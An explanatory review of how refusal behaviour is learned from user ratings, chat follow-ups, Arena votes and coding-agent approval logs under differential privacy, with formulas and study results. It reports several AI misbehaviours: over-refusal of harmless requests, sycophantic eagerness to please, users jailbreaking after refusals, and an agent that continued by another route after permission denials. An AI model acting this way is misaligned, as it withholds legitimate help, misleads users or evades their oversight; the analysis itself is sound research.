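# Learning safety and refusal behaviour from aggregated user feedback under privacy constraints

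## How user feedback becomes refusal behaviour, and where privacy protection enters

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, first learn to predict text from large collections of writing. Developers then train them further on human judgments of their responses, which teaches them, among other things, when to refuse all or part of a request or action. Traditionally, paid annotators have made these judgments by following written guidelines. Developers now also use user feedback, which is any user reaction that can serve as a training signal, such as a rating, a follow-up message, or the approval or denial of an AI agent's proposed action.

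User feedback costs little to collect and comes from the people who use the model. It is also personal, because each rating is attached to a conversation that may concern an illness, a debt or a crime. Developers can protect the people involved by deleting parts of the data, pooling it across many users or adding randomness to it, but each of these measures can remove information useful for training.

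### One thumbs-down, from click to retrained model

Suppose a nurse writing a patient leaflet asks a chatbot how much paracetamol is dangerous in one day. The chatbot declines to answer and offers a helpline number. The nurse clicks thumbs-down.

When a user rates a response, the developer can collect the conversation as well as the rating. According to Anthropic's policy for consumer products, *Is my data used for model training?*, the company stores the entire related conversation for up to five years, removes the link to the user's ID before using it, and may train models on it. For business products, Anthropic's *Is my data used for training* says the company also removes the link to the customer's ID. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* says the company takes steps to reduce the personal information in training datasets. The help-centre version of that page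 adds that people who have opted out of training can still send a rating, and that the whole conversation may then be used for training along with the rating.

Privacy protection already excludes useful context at this stage. Anthropic does not combine feedback with the user's other conversations, so the record excludes earlier chats about ward rounds that would have made the paracetamol question look innocent.

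The developer then pools the record with others and trains on them. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes such a pipeline at Meta, which used the heart-shaped "Love" reaction in the company's chatbot. Users gave a heart to about 0.1% of messages. The team assembled a million examples, each with up to ten turns of conversation, and oversampled responses with hearts until they made up 10% of the set. A response without a heart counted as a zero, so a refusal without one got the same label whether or not it angered the user. The team used these examples to train a reward model, which learns from human judgments to score responses, and used its scores to train the chatbot. They then tested each new version on at least a million prompts from live users.

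After the model is released, the cycle repeats. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly collected simulated users' conversations with the latest model, along with their thumbs up or down, and used them to retrain it. Each round of feedback covers only the current model's behaviour. If the nurse's click and thousands like it make the model answer dosage questions, the next round will contain few refusals of such questions for anyone to rate, and a mistake in the first round becomes harder to notice.

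### From judgments to a changed model

The older training methods need preference pairs: two responses to the same prompt, with a label for the one a person preferred. To turn such choices into scores, researchers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 model of paired comparisons:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the preferred response, $y_l$ the other response, and $r$ a hidden score for how good a response is. The probability that $y_w$ is preferred is 50% if the two scores are equal and 88% if $y_w$ scores two points higher. Developers fit a reward model by finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. They then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

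Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that only differences in score matter in this formula. Adding ten points to the score of every response to a prompt leaves the predicted choices unchanged. This is a limitation for refusals, because a pair can show that someone liked a refusal less than an answer, but not whether either was acceptable.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced, does without the separate reward model. For any given reward, the penalised training objective has a known best solution, and one can turn that solution round to express the reward through the model's own probabilities. The result contains an awkward term that depends on the prompt alone. Both responses in a pair share the prompt, so the term cancels, and what remains is a loss that ordinary training can minimise:

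$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,r_\theta(y_w) - r_\theta(y_l)\,]\big)\Big], \qquad r_\theta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

- $D$ is the set of preference pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ the average over it.
- $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with weights $\theta$, gives response $y$ to prompt $x$.
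- $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, usually a frozen copy from before this training.
- $r_\theta(y)$ measures how much more probable response $y$ has become since then; multiplied by $\beta$, it takes the place of the score $r$.
- $\beta$ is a positive number that controls how far the model may drift from the reference.
- $x$, $y_w$, $y_l$ and $\sigma$ mean what they meant above.

At the start, the two models assign the same probabilities, so $r_\theta$ is zero for both responses and the loss for each pair is $\log 2$, about 0.69. The loss falls as the ratio of the trained model's probability to the reference model's becomes larger for the preferred response than for the rejected one.

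The nurse's click does not fit. The nurse saw one response and disliked it; there is no $y_w$. A developer could generate a second response and ask someone to compare the two, but that means paying for the annotation that free feedback was supposed to replace. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, removed the need for a second response. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, named after the psychologists whose account of how people weigh gains and losses inspired it, trains on single responses marked good or bad. In the compact form that *SLIME* (2026), a later paper on preference training, gives, the loss for one response is

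$$\begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\big(1-\sigma(\beta(r_\theta - z_0))\big) & \text{if a person marked it good}\\[2pt] \lambda_U\,\sigma(\beta(r_\theta - z_0)) & \text{if a person marked it bad}\end{cases}$$

where $r_\theta$ measures, as in DPO, how much more probable the response has become since training began, $z_0$ estimates the model's overall drift from the reference, and $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ set the weight of good and bad examples. Applied to the nurse's click, the second line lowers the probability of that refusal. It does not specify what should take its place, which could be a full answer, a careful partial one, or the same refusal in politer words.

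Williams and colleagues chose KTO because providers mostly get thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, not comparisons. KTO can also handle lopsided data. Ethayarajh and colleagues discarded 90% of the good examples for a 7-billion-parameter model, raised $\lambda_D$ to compensate, and still beat DPO. KTO also beat DPO when they kept only one response per prompt, which cut the data by 72%. They evaluated the models using GPT-4's judgments of overall quality and benchmarks in mathematics, coding and reasoning, so the results show that unpaired feedback can train a good general assistant, but not whether that assistant refuses the right requests.

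Where avoiding bad outputs matters most, as in preventing toxic text, they suggest giving the bad examples more total weight than the good ones. That makes sense for toxic outputs, but if the bad examples are responses that users marked thumbs-down, the extra weight also pushes the model harder away from every refusal a user disliked, including the correct ones.

### What differential privacy guarantees

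Taking the nurse's ID off the record leaves the nurse's words in it, and a model can memorise words. Differential privacy offers a guarantee of another kind, about how much any one contribution can affect what comes out. Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues (2023), in *How to DP-fy ML*, give the usual definition. A randomised procedure $M$, which may be an entire training run, is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if

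$$\Pr[M(D)\in S] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S] + \delta$$

for every set $S$ of possible outputs and every two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one protected unit. The parameter $\delta$ is a small allowance for exceeding the bound; with $\delta = 0$ the guarantee is "pure".

Epsilon (ε) is easiest to understand as a limit on what an observer can learn. Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) prove this for preference labels in *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment*. Under a pure guarantee, seeing the output changes an observer's odds about a label by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. At ε = 1 that factor is about 2.7, so an employer who thought there was a 50% chance that the nurse had clicked thumbs-down could end up between 27% and 73% sure, however they studied the model. At ε = 0 the output does not depend on the data, so the model learns nothing from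 it. Ponomareva and colleagues report that ε is usually below 1 for simple statistics, while deep learning practitioners often accept values up to 10. At ε = 10 the factor is about 22,000, so the formal bound alone rules out very little.

The privacy guarantee holds whatever the developer later does with the protected output, provided the raw data isn't used again. If the ratings are private when they reach the server, so is every model that learns only from them. Ponomareva and colleagues write that protection is generally harder the closer it is applied to the raw data. Protecting the data itself is hardest because the result must be safe for every later use, and developers commonly protect the training run instead.

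Jiang and colleagues show that the epsilons of successive uses of the same data add up, so each reuse weakens the privacy bound. A developer who trains on the nurse's click in five rounds at ε = 1 each can guarantee only ε = 5 overall, which loosens the bound to a factor of about 148. The feedback loop makes such reuse likely.

### Whom to trust, and what to protect

Under central privacy, a trusted collector holds the raw data and adds noise to results, for instance through DP-SGD, which limits each example's effect on a model update and adds noise to the sum. Under local privacy, users don't need to trust the collector, because each user's device randomises the data before sending it. For a yes-or-no rating, randomised response sometimes flips the answer. Local privacy makes results less accurate because, as *A glossary of differential privacy terms* explains, local methods must add noise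 to every data point and not just to the final statistics. Conversations are also far harder to randomise usefully than clicks. A developer that already stores whole conversations is working in the central setting, whether or not its users would choose to trust it.

Federated training with secure aggregation falls between local and central privacy. Devices compute model updates on their own data, and the server receives only the sum. Ponomareva and colleagues compare how much noise each device must add. Where local privacy would need noise of size 1 from each of $n$ devices, a distributed scheme typically needs about $1/\sqrt{n}$ from each, or 0.01 for ten thousand devices.

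An ε also means little until the reader knows what unit of data it protects. Jiang and colleagues protect only the label, meaning which of two responses the person preferred, and treat the prompt and responses as public. This suits their intended datasets, such as summaries of public Reddit posts. They warn that it is insufficient when the prompts are sensitive, and for feedback on refusals the prompt is often the most sensitive part. The nurse may care more about keeping the question about dangerous doses of paracetamol private than about who learns of the thumbs-down.

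Protecting the whole record covers the question as well, but only one record at a time. *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2024) explains that people who contribute more records therefore get weaker protection. If the nurse rates ten responses, a record-level ε of 1 guarantees only ε = 10 for the ten together. User-level privacy protects everything one person contributed. In *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025) define it by letting the two datasets differ in all of one user's contributions. They also define a version that protects all of one user's labels but treats the text as public. Two developers can therefore both announce ε = 1 while giving the nurse very different protection.

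### Two refusal errors and one satisfaction score

Training on refusals has to reduce both compliance with dangerous requests and over-refusal, which means refusing harmless requests such as the nurse's. If a person in crisis had sent the same words, refusal might have been right, and that person might well have clicked thumbs-down too.

The trouble with a single average shows up in a small calculation. Let $q$ be the share of requests that are dangerous, $a$ the share of dangerous requests the model complies with, and $b$ the share of harmless requests it refuses. If users approve of every answer and disapprove of every refusal, the average approval is

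$$qa + (1-q)(1-b)$$

which goes up when over-refusal falls and also goes up when dangerous compliance rises. Take 10,000 requests, ten of them dangerous, and a model that refuses those ten along with 200 harmless ones. It scores 97.9%. A model that refuses only the ten dangerous requests scores 99.9%. A model that never refuses anything scores 100%.

Real users are less uniform than that. But even if they were ideal judges, and people with dangerous requests approved of being refused, complying with all ten dangerous requests would lower the model's average approval by only 0.1 percentage points, the same as ten needless refusals. An average weights errors by how often they occur, and dangerous requests are rare. To track both errors, a developer needs to measure the share of dangerous requests the model complies with and, separately, the share of safe requests it refuses. Somebody therefore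 has to determine which requests were dangerous, because a thumbs-down doesn't show that.

Han and colleagues encountered the first version of the problem in Meta's pipeline. Their reward model sometimes gave valid refusals lower scores, because users seldom respond to a refusal with a heart, even when it is right. Filtering the training data with a safety classifier helped only marginally. They left the user signal unchanged and added a separate safety reward model to teach the chatbot when to refuse, trained on expert annotators' judgments of responses to adversarial prompts.

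Whether protected user feedback can teach refusal therefore comes down to two questions. Is the feedback a valid guide to safety, so that unlimited ratings with no protection at all would lead to the right refusals? And does enough of it survive protection for a model to learn from? The mathematics of private learning mostly addresses the second. Zhang and colleagues prove that for $n$ users with $m$ ratings each, and a simple reward model with $d$ features, the worst-case error of any user-level private method is at least of the order of

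$$\frac{d}{\sqrt{nm}} + \frac{\sqrt{d}}{\sqrt{m}\,n\,\varepsilon}$$

The first term is ordinary sampling error, and the second is the extra error caused by privacy protection. Both shrink as the number of users grows, the second faster than the first. But the proof assumes that the ratings follow the Bradley-Terry model under the true reward. If users consistently mark down correct refusals, that assumption fails, and more ratings or a larger ε will only bring the model closer to the wrong reward.

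## What users' ratings say about refusals

The nurse's thumbs-down marked a mistaken refusal. A person in crisis might give the same rating to a correct refusal only because it was unwelcome. Another user might agree that the model should refuse, but object to a curt refusal that gave no reason.

A developer would want the model to learn to answer after a mistaken refusal, stay the same after a correct but unwelcome one, and make the same decision in better words after a badly phrased one. But the user's rating is the same in all three cases and has the same effect in training.

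### Refusals in logged conversations

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, looked for feedback in two public collections of conversations. WildChat users got free access to OpenAI's models in exchange for sharing their logs, while LMSYS-Chat-1M users were mostly trying models out. The researchers ignored ratings and sorted users' follow-up messages into praise, no feedback, and four kinds of negative feedback: rephrasing the request, pointing out an error, correcting an error, and asking for missing information.

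They labelled 109 conversations by hand and used GPT-4o-mini to label a larger sample. On the hand-labelled conversations, GPT-4o-mini found only 36% of the feedback, and 39% of the messages it marked as feedback were not feedback.

The team then compared responses that drew negative feedback, responses that drew praise, and a random sample. Refusals made up about 2.5% of responses in LMSYS and under 1% in WildChat, with no meaningful difference between the three groups. Liu and colleagues conclude that users mostly react to poor answers, not refusals. The evidence for this is weak because a thousand LMSYS responses would contain only about 25 refusals. Refusals would have to be roughly 50% more common among the criticised responses for the difference to be distinguishable from chance. Errors in labelling the feedback would make a difference even harder to detect.

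They may also have missed some refusals, because they identified them by grouping responses with similar text. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, had language models label refusals in the same two collections and got higher rates: 6% to 22% of responses in LMSYS, depending on the model, and 2% to 6% in ordinary WildChat traffic. These rates are not strictly comparable with the earlier ones, because Kireyev also counted refusals for lack of ability and used a version of WildChat that keeps conversations flagged as risky.

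Kireyev mainly studied what users do after a refusal. Because chatbots choose their words partly at random, the same model sometimes refuses a prompt and sometimes answers a nearly identical one. Comparing what users did next in each case gives an estimate of the effect of the refusal itself. Kireyev had enough data for 13 combinations of model and user group. In seven of them, a refusal lowered the share of users who sent another message by 3 to 17 percentage points, and the other six showed no clear effect. Users who leave after a refusal give no feedback in words.

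Among users who wrote something after a refusal, 58% retried or rephrased the request. Another 20% tried to jailbreak the model, or trick it into ignoring its safety training, compared with 6.5% of users who had received an answer. Liu and colleagues looked for rephrasing as one kind of negative feedback. A dataset built their way therefore counts a rephrased request against the refusal, whether it comes from a nurse explaining about the leaflet or from someone finding a new way to disguise a question about weapons.

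Praise is also an unreliable guide to when a model should refuse. Liu and colleagues found that, in both collections, prompts that led to positive feedback were slightly more toxic than random prompts. In the examples they read, some users praised the model for not refusing improper requests. Some LMSYS users trying to jailbreak a model praised it to encourage it to carry out harmful tasks.

The team also trained two small models on this feedback with KTO. Vicuna-7B, trained on LMSYS feedback, stayed at 6.09 on one benchmark of general quality but fell from 26.0 to 21.3 on a harder one. Mistral-7B, trained on WildChat feedback, improved on both.

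### Votes between two responses

Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, gives clearer evidence of how much people dislike refusals. Users there see two models' responses to their prompt and vote for one or declare a tie. *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) analysed 49,938 of these comparisons. It used a classifier with 88% accuracy to separate ethical refusals from technical ones, such as when a model has no access to live data.

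| Type of response | Won | Lost | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 36% | 33% | 31% |
| Answer with an ethical disclaimer | 38% | 34% | 28% |
| Refusal for technical reasons | 16% | 46% | 39% |
| Refusal on ethical grounds | 8% | 51% | 41% |

When the other model gave an ordinary answer, ethical refusals won only 4% of the time.

Pasch tested whether voters were more likely to favour justified refusals by running the prompts behind the ethical refusals through OpenAI's moderation tool, which flags content such as hate, violence and illegal activity. The tool left 70% of the prompts unflagged. Refusals of unflagged prompts won 7% of votes and lost 55%, while refusals of flagged prompts won 11% and lost 43%.

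So voters do distinguish between refusals of flagged and unflagged prompts, but not by much. If every refusal of an unflagged prompt was a mistake and every refusal of a flagged one was correct, a given ethical refusal has a 70% chance of being mistaken before the vote is known. By Pasch's figures, that chance rises to about 75% if the refusal lost and falls to about 60% if it won. Voters may distinguish even less than this, because flagged prompts probably make the other model refuse more often too. Two refusals are likely to end in a tie, which would reduce the losses without any voter approving of the refusal.

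Wording mattered as well. Among ethical refusals, those one standard deviation longer had a win rate 9 percentage points higher, a larger difference than the 4 points between flagged and unflagged prompts. Refusals closer in content to the user's prompt also had slightly higher win rates. Training on these votes could therefore make a model's refusals longer without improving its judgment about when to refuse.

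Chatbot Arena's users are also a self-selected group, and they choose what to ask. In *User preferences for large language model refusals*, Kireyev and Vitorino (2025) allow for this in their analysis of votes from the site by jointly modelling users' preference for making risky prompts and their choice between responses.

### Experiments in which the researchers know who is right

Researchers can't tell for certain from logs and votes what a user meant to do. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, avoided this problem by assigning the motives themselves. They had 480 people in the United States each rate eight responses on seven-point scales. The requests were neutrally worded, such as a request for classic jokes. Participants imagined either a harmless motive, such as compiling a light-hearted book, or a malicious one, such as finding jokes to turn against a group of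 people. The response was a full answer, a flat refusal, a refusal with an explanation, an offer of something related, or "partial compliance", which gave general information but nothing the user could act on.

The participants' ratings depended most on whether the response matched their expectations, and hardly at all on their motive. They preferred full answers to every kind of refusal, including when they were playing someone malicious. People in the malicious role who were correctly refused reacted worse than people in the harmless role who were wrongly refused. If real users behaved like this, a bad rating would be weak evidence that the refusal was right rather than wrong.

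That last result warrants some caution because Zheng and colleagues could not check whether participants stayed in role, and a person pretending to want something harmful loses nothing when the model refuses.

The type of refusal had a large effect on ratings. Partial compliance reduced positive ratings by less than half as much as a flat refusal did. By design, it includes no statement that the model is withholding anything, so some participants may have liked it because they didn't notice a refusal. In contrast, the five reward models that Zheng and colleagues tested, and GPT-4o acting as a judge, often ranked partial compliance lowest of all the refusals.

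Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, studied refusals for lack of knowledge, where the alternative may be a false answer. Each of their 599 participants rated 18 responses to general questions on topics such as health and law. Depending on the group, none, two or four were refusals, and the rest were half correct and half false answers. In the refusals, some groups saw only a statement that the AI was unable to answer. Others also saw a reason, either that it had found too little information or that the information conflicted.

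Participants were most satisfied with correct answers, then with false ones, and least with refusals. They rated the false answers as less accurate than the correct ones, so they were not simply deceived. Nahar and colleagues therefore warn against relaxing a system's refusals merely because users are dissatisfied.

When users received only two refusals, giving a reason raised their satisfaction with the refusals from 1.23 to 1.91 on a five-point scale. When they received four, the rise from 1.24 to 1.41 was too small to distinguish from chance. A refusal's rating therefore depends partly on how many others the user has just received. A developer who sees only one exchange could mistake a user's irritation at repeated refusals for a fault in that particular refusal.

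### 572 corrected labels

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WILDREWARD*, tried to remove misleading reactions to refusals before training. They classified 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat and found that about 82% were neutral, 17% negative and 1% positive. Liu and colleagues found feedback in more than half of users' later messages in their hand-labelled conversations, so the measured share depends heavily on what counts as feedback.

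For the full dataset, Peng and colleagues had the language model gpt-oss-120b sort users' follow-up messages into five levels, from explicit rejection to explicit satisfaction, and choose the neutral level when in doubt. They moved about 12,000 neutral examples into the positive group because the user had praised the chatbot at a nearby point while discussing the same subject, and they discarded the rest. That left about 186,000 examples for training a reward model.

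While checking examples by hand, the team had noticed users complaining about correct refusals. They asked gpt-oss-120b to look through the negative examples for such cases, and it corrected about 572 labels, or 0.3% of the dataset. They then tested the smaller of their two reward models on pairs of responses, with and without this step:

| Test | With corrections | Without corrections |
|---|---|---|
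| Sensitive prompt: prefers the refusal | 90.4% | 28.5% |
| Harmless prompt: prefers the helpful answer | 72.0% | 97.0% |

Without the corrections, the reward model favoured answering almost regardless of the request, so its 97% score on harmless prompts does not show that it had learned to recognise them. The corrections restored the preference for refusing sensitive requests, but with them the model failed to prefer the helpful answer for more than a quarter of harmless prompts.

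This is a surprisingly large change for so few labels, and they may not account for all of it. When the team instead left out the extra positive examples, which were not aimed at refusals, the score on sensitive prompts also fell, to 68.3%. The reward model's scoring of refusals seems to have been unstable in general. The corrections came from a second model, not from users. It read each request and judged whether refusing it had been right.

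### When bad ratings do reveal over-refusal

Complaints about refusals still have some value. Many of the unflagged prompts in Pasch's data were light-hearted jokes, questions about cheating in video games and the like, and models that refuse those are very probably too cautious. Voters also voted against these refusals more often than others. Although one lost vote means little, a gap of 12 percentage points in the loss rate is easy to detect across thousands of votes. If refusals about medicine doses lose much more often than refusals about explosives, a developer has good reason to reread the medical ones.

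The follow-up message can be more useful than the rating because it can supply context the model lacked, as when the nurse explains about the leaflet. But an attacker can make up the same story, so someone still has to decide whether the answer would be safe to give to everyone who might tell that story.

Inconsistent behaviour can also point to a wrong decision. Kireyev found that Vicuna-13B had both refused and fulfilled an identical request for a violent gangster speech. Unless the context differed, at least one decision was wrong. The user who got the speech carried on and the one who was refused left, but users might well do the same if the speech had been dangerous.

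Bad phrasing is the easiest fault to isolate, because a developer can keep the decision to refuse fixed, vary the wording at random and compare the ratings, much as in the experiments. A developer cannot tell a mistaken refusal from a correct but unwelcome one by ratings alone, but can use them to choose which refusals to review.

### People who never rate

Most users never rate a response. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) reports that developers using a chat tool at Google rated about 0.6% of its responses. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) cites feedback rates of 0.5% to 5% for deployed products. In its simulations, dissatisfied users are up to ten times as likely to give feedback as satisfied ones.

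A bias of that size can make a refusal look unpopular when most users accept it. Suppose 1,000 people meet a refusal, of whom 800 accept it and 200 resent it. If 1% of the first group click thumbs-up and 10% of the second click thumbs-down, the developer receives 8 good ratings and 20 bad ones. About 71% of the ratings are negative, even though 80% of users accepted the refusal. Follow-up messages avoid this bias, but they leave out everyone who quits after a refusal and, depending on the developer's policy, those who opt out of training.

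The thumbs buttons also miss some of the complaints that matter most for safety. In interviews for *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026), participants readily used the thumbs for unhelpful responses, but some who wanted to report a potentially harmful response searched the menus for another way, because they saw the thumbs as a simple vote.

Other users like the harmful response, so they don't complain. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined thumbs ratings of conversations with Claude and found that conversations that could weaken a user's judgment or control over their decisions received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The ratings covered whole conversations, so they don't show which response people liked, or whether they would have liked a more careful one just as much. The result still fits OpenAI's experience in 2025, when it withdrew a GPT-4o update that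 had made the model too eager to please.

People outside a conversation cannot rate it. If a chatbot helps a man find out where his former partner now lives, he may well click thumbs-up, and she will never see the exchange. Users can complain about needless refusals, but many of the people harmed when the model should have refused have no way to do so. Even if every user rated every response, the developer would therefore hear far more about needless refusals than about missing ones.

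## What approvals and denials of agent actions say about danger

Users rate a chatbot's response after reading it, but they often have to approve or deny an AI agent's actions beforehand, because the agent can also run commands and change files. If a coding agent tries to delete a folder while tidying up a project, the programmer can stop it before the folder is deleted. Denials might therefore provide evidence that ratings lack about when a model should have held back.

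### A log that looks like safety labels

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reads files without asking. In manual mode it needs approval to edit a file or run a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system). An example prompt in Anthropic's documentation shows the description "Run the test suite", the command `npm test`, and a question about whether to proceed. The user can answer yes or no, answer yes and turn off future prompts for that command, or switch to automatic approval.

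Claude Code can export a log entry for each decision to approve or deny an action. According to Anthropic, the entry records the tool, the decision ("accept" or "reject"), and whether the user or a stored setting made it. This pairing of an action with a yes or no is the kind of data KTO needs. The agent usually waits for an answer, so the log doesn't depend on the few people who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and those who answer do so knowing their own files are at risk. Developers can also turn these decisions directly into a training reward.

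Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. An earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. Most commands are harmless, so even a careful user would approve most of them, and a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. But when Claude Code presents a plan for approval, users reject it 39% of the time.

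### One dangerous command per session

To find out whether people notice danger, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did nothing harmful.

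Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, denied the command. Anthropic ran the same commands through auto mode, in which a classifier decides which actions to block. The classifier blocked 937 of them, or 89%. In 800 cases it blocked a command that the tester had approved, and in six cases it allowed a command that the tester had denied.

Testers denied about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. This decline is known as approval fatigue, in which people who answer many similar prompts stop reading them. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people, and Anthropic does not report whether it randomised the timing. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports the same habit among programmers. A third of the 107 survey respondents who answered questions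 about permissions said they had become less careful over time.

The 13.6% figure may not hold for real work. Testers in an artificial environment had no code of their own to lose, so they had less reason to read each prompt than a programmer connected to a company database. But the commands were clearly dangerous, and real mistakes can be harder to spot. Anthropic was also testing its own product and published the results in the post that announced auto mode as the default.

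In an earlier, less favourable test, the classifier missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions. Anthropic wrote that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for people who carefully check every action.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded 6.3% of the manually approved sessions as containing serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. This comparison avoids the artificial setting, but the manually approved and auto mode sessions may have involved different kinds of work.

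### The odds of danger after a click

How much should a denial change a developer's estimate that a command was dangerous? By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(\text{dangerous}\mid\text{denied})}{P(\text{safe}\mid\text{denied})} = \frac{P(\text{denied}\mid\text{dangerous})}{P(\text{denied}\mid\text{safe})}\times\frac{P(\text{dangerous})}{P(\text{safe})}$$

The first fraction on the right is the factor by which a denial multiplies the odds of danger. Suppose users deny 13.6% of dangerous commands, as the testers did, and 3% of safe ones, which is the denial rate for all Claude Code prompts. The factor is then 0.136/0.03, or about 4.5. For an approval it is 0.864/0.97, or about 0.9, so an approval barely changes the odds.

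If 100 of 100,000 commands are dangerous, users deny about 14 of the dangerous ones and 2,997 of the safe ones. A denied command then has a 0.45% chance of being dangerous, compared with 0.1% for all commands. If the developer trains on denied commands as dangerous and approved commands as safe, about 220 safe commands are labelled dangerous for each dangerous command labelled correctly, and 86 dangerous commands are labelled safe. Randomising the labels for privacy would make both denials and approvals weaker evidence of whether a command is dangerous.

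These factors are only illustrative, because the 3% comes from real users on their own projects and the 13.6% comes from paid testers. The factor for a denial would be 13.6 if the testers denied 1% of safe commands, but only 1.4 if they denied 10%.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports an independent experiment that measured both rates in the same people. In it, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day. One group of 34 had to approve or deny each of the assistant's 18 actions. Eleven actions were necessary for the tasks the user had set, and seven went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

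This group denied 59.6% of the unrequested actions and about 6% of the necessary ones. A denial therefore multiplied the odds that an action was unrequested by about 10, and an approval multiplied them by about 0.4. These decisions were far more informative than the Claude Code estimate suggests, but the participants made only 18 each, which left little time for fatigue. Unrequested actions also aren't always dangerous. Participants approved an unrequested call to the airport 88% of the time, but a public post about the user's travels only 21% of the time.

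### Other reasons for a yes or a no

People approve some actions out of haste or habit. One of the 18 practitioners Salerno and colleagues interviewed described reading nothing when a delivery was due in three hours. In their survey, 21% said they approved requests by default and 34% said they skimmed them.

An approval can also reflect trust. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes an Anthropic study in which experienced users approved more actions automatically but also interrupted the agent more often. These users may let an action through because they expect to step in later. A log of approvals alone would omit their objections.

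A user may also approve an action because they know something that makes it safe. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 82% said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. For example, wiping a database is harmless if it is a disposable copy, and the programmer may know this without ever having typed it. If the training data doesn't include that fact, the model may learn that wiping databases is generally acceptable. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* acknowledges that the company's classifier can also lack this kind of context.

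Sometimes the user can't tell what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that uninformative prompts contributed to 31 of them. The command `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but it runs whatever code the script contains.

Approval rates also depend on the design of the permission system. A second group in Yan's experiment first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about. The group that decided on every action approved 40%. The comparison isn't exact, because people who chose "never" didn't see those prompts, but the second group approved each of the seven unrequested actions more often. Both groups reported feeling highly in control.

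Denials are also ambiguous. Two thirds of Salerno and colleagues' respondents were less likely to grant a request that didn't fit the task, whether or not it was dangerous. One interviewee preferred to delete files personally, even when the deletion was justified.

A denial also doesn't show how much the user meant to forbid. Someone who stops an agent from reading a password file may object to opening that file, or to any action that needs the password. After one interviewee refused several requests, the agent stopped asking and continued by another route. If training only makes the denied command less likely, the model could learn to use another route instead.

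### Decisions that never reach the log

Once a user sets an "always allow" rule, they make no further decisions about the actions it covers. Coding agents have good reason to store these rules because, as *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) explains, users who must approve the same operations in every session end up approving everything. In Claude Code, a "don't ask again" answer for a shell command applies permanently to that command in that project.

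These rules are common and often very broad. Anthropic found that 49.5% of active command-line users had created one for shell commands by June 2026. Most of these rules let the agent run any program in a language such as Python, which is almost the same as allowing everything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off.

The rules also distort the decisions that remain. Suppose a programmer answers 1,000 prompts and denies 30, or 3%. A rule then covers 800 commands that the programmer always approved. The next 1,000 commands produce only 200 prompts, and the same 30 denials are now 15% of them, although the programmer's judgment hasn't changed. If the developer counts the automatic runs as approvals, the one click that created the rule becomes 800 positive labels. The source field in the log distinguishes automatic runs from the programmer's own approvals,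 but it doesn't show what the programmer would have decided each time.

Auto mode leaves users even fewer actions to approve or deny. Since August 14, 2026, it has been the default for new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans, unless the user or an administrator sets another mode. Claude Code returns to manual approval after auto mode's classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. Logs from auto mode sessions therefore consist mostly of the classifier's decisions, and a model trained on them would mainly learn to imitate the classifier.

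### Where users' decisions are more informative

Plan reviews are a better source than approval prompts for single commands. An answer that is yes 97% of the time can carry at most 0.19 bits of information, while one that is no 39% of the time can carry up to 0.96 bits, close to the one bit in a fair coin toss. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) also finds that plans and previews of file changes give reviewers the most information, while most approval prompts in deployed products show only a command on a single line. A user might reject a plan because it is slow or misunderstands the request, so a rejection still isn't a safety label, but it is more likely to be a considered decision.

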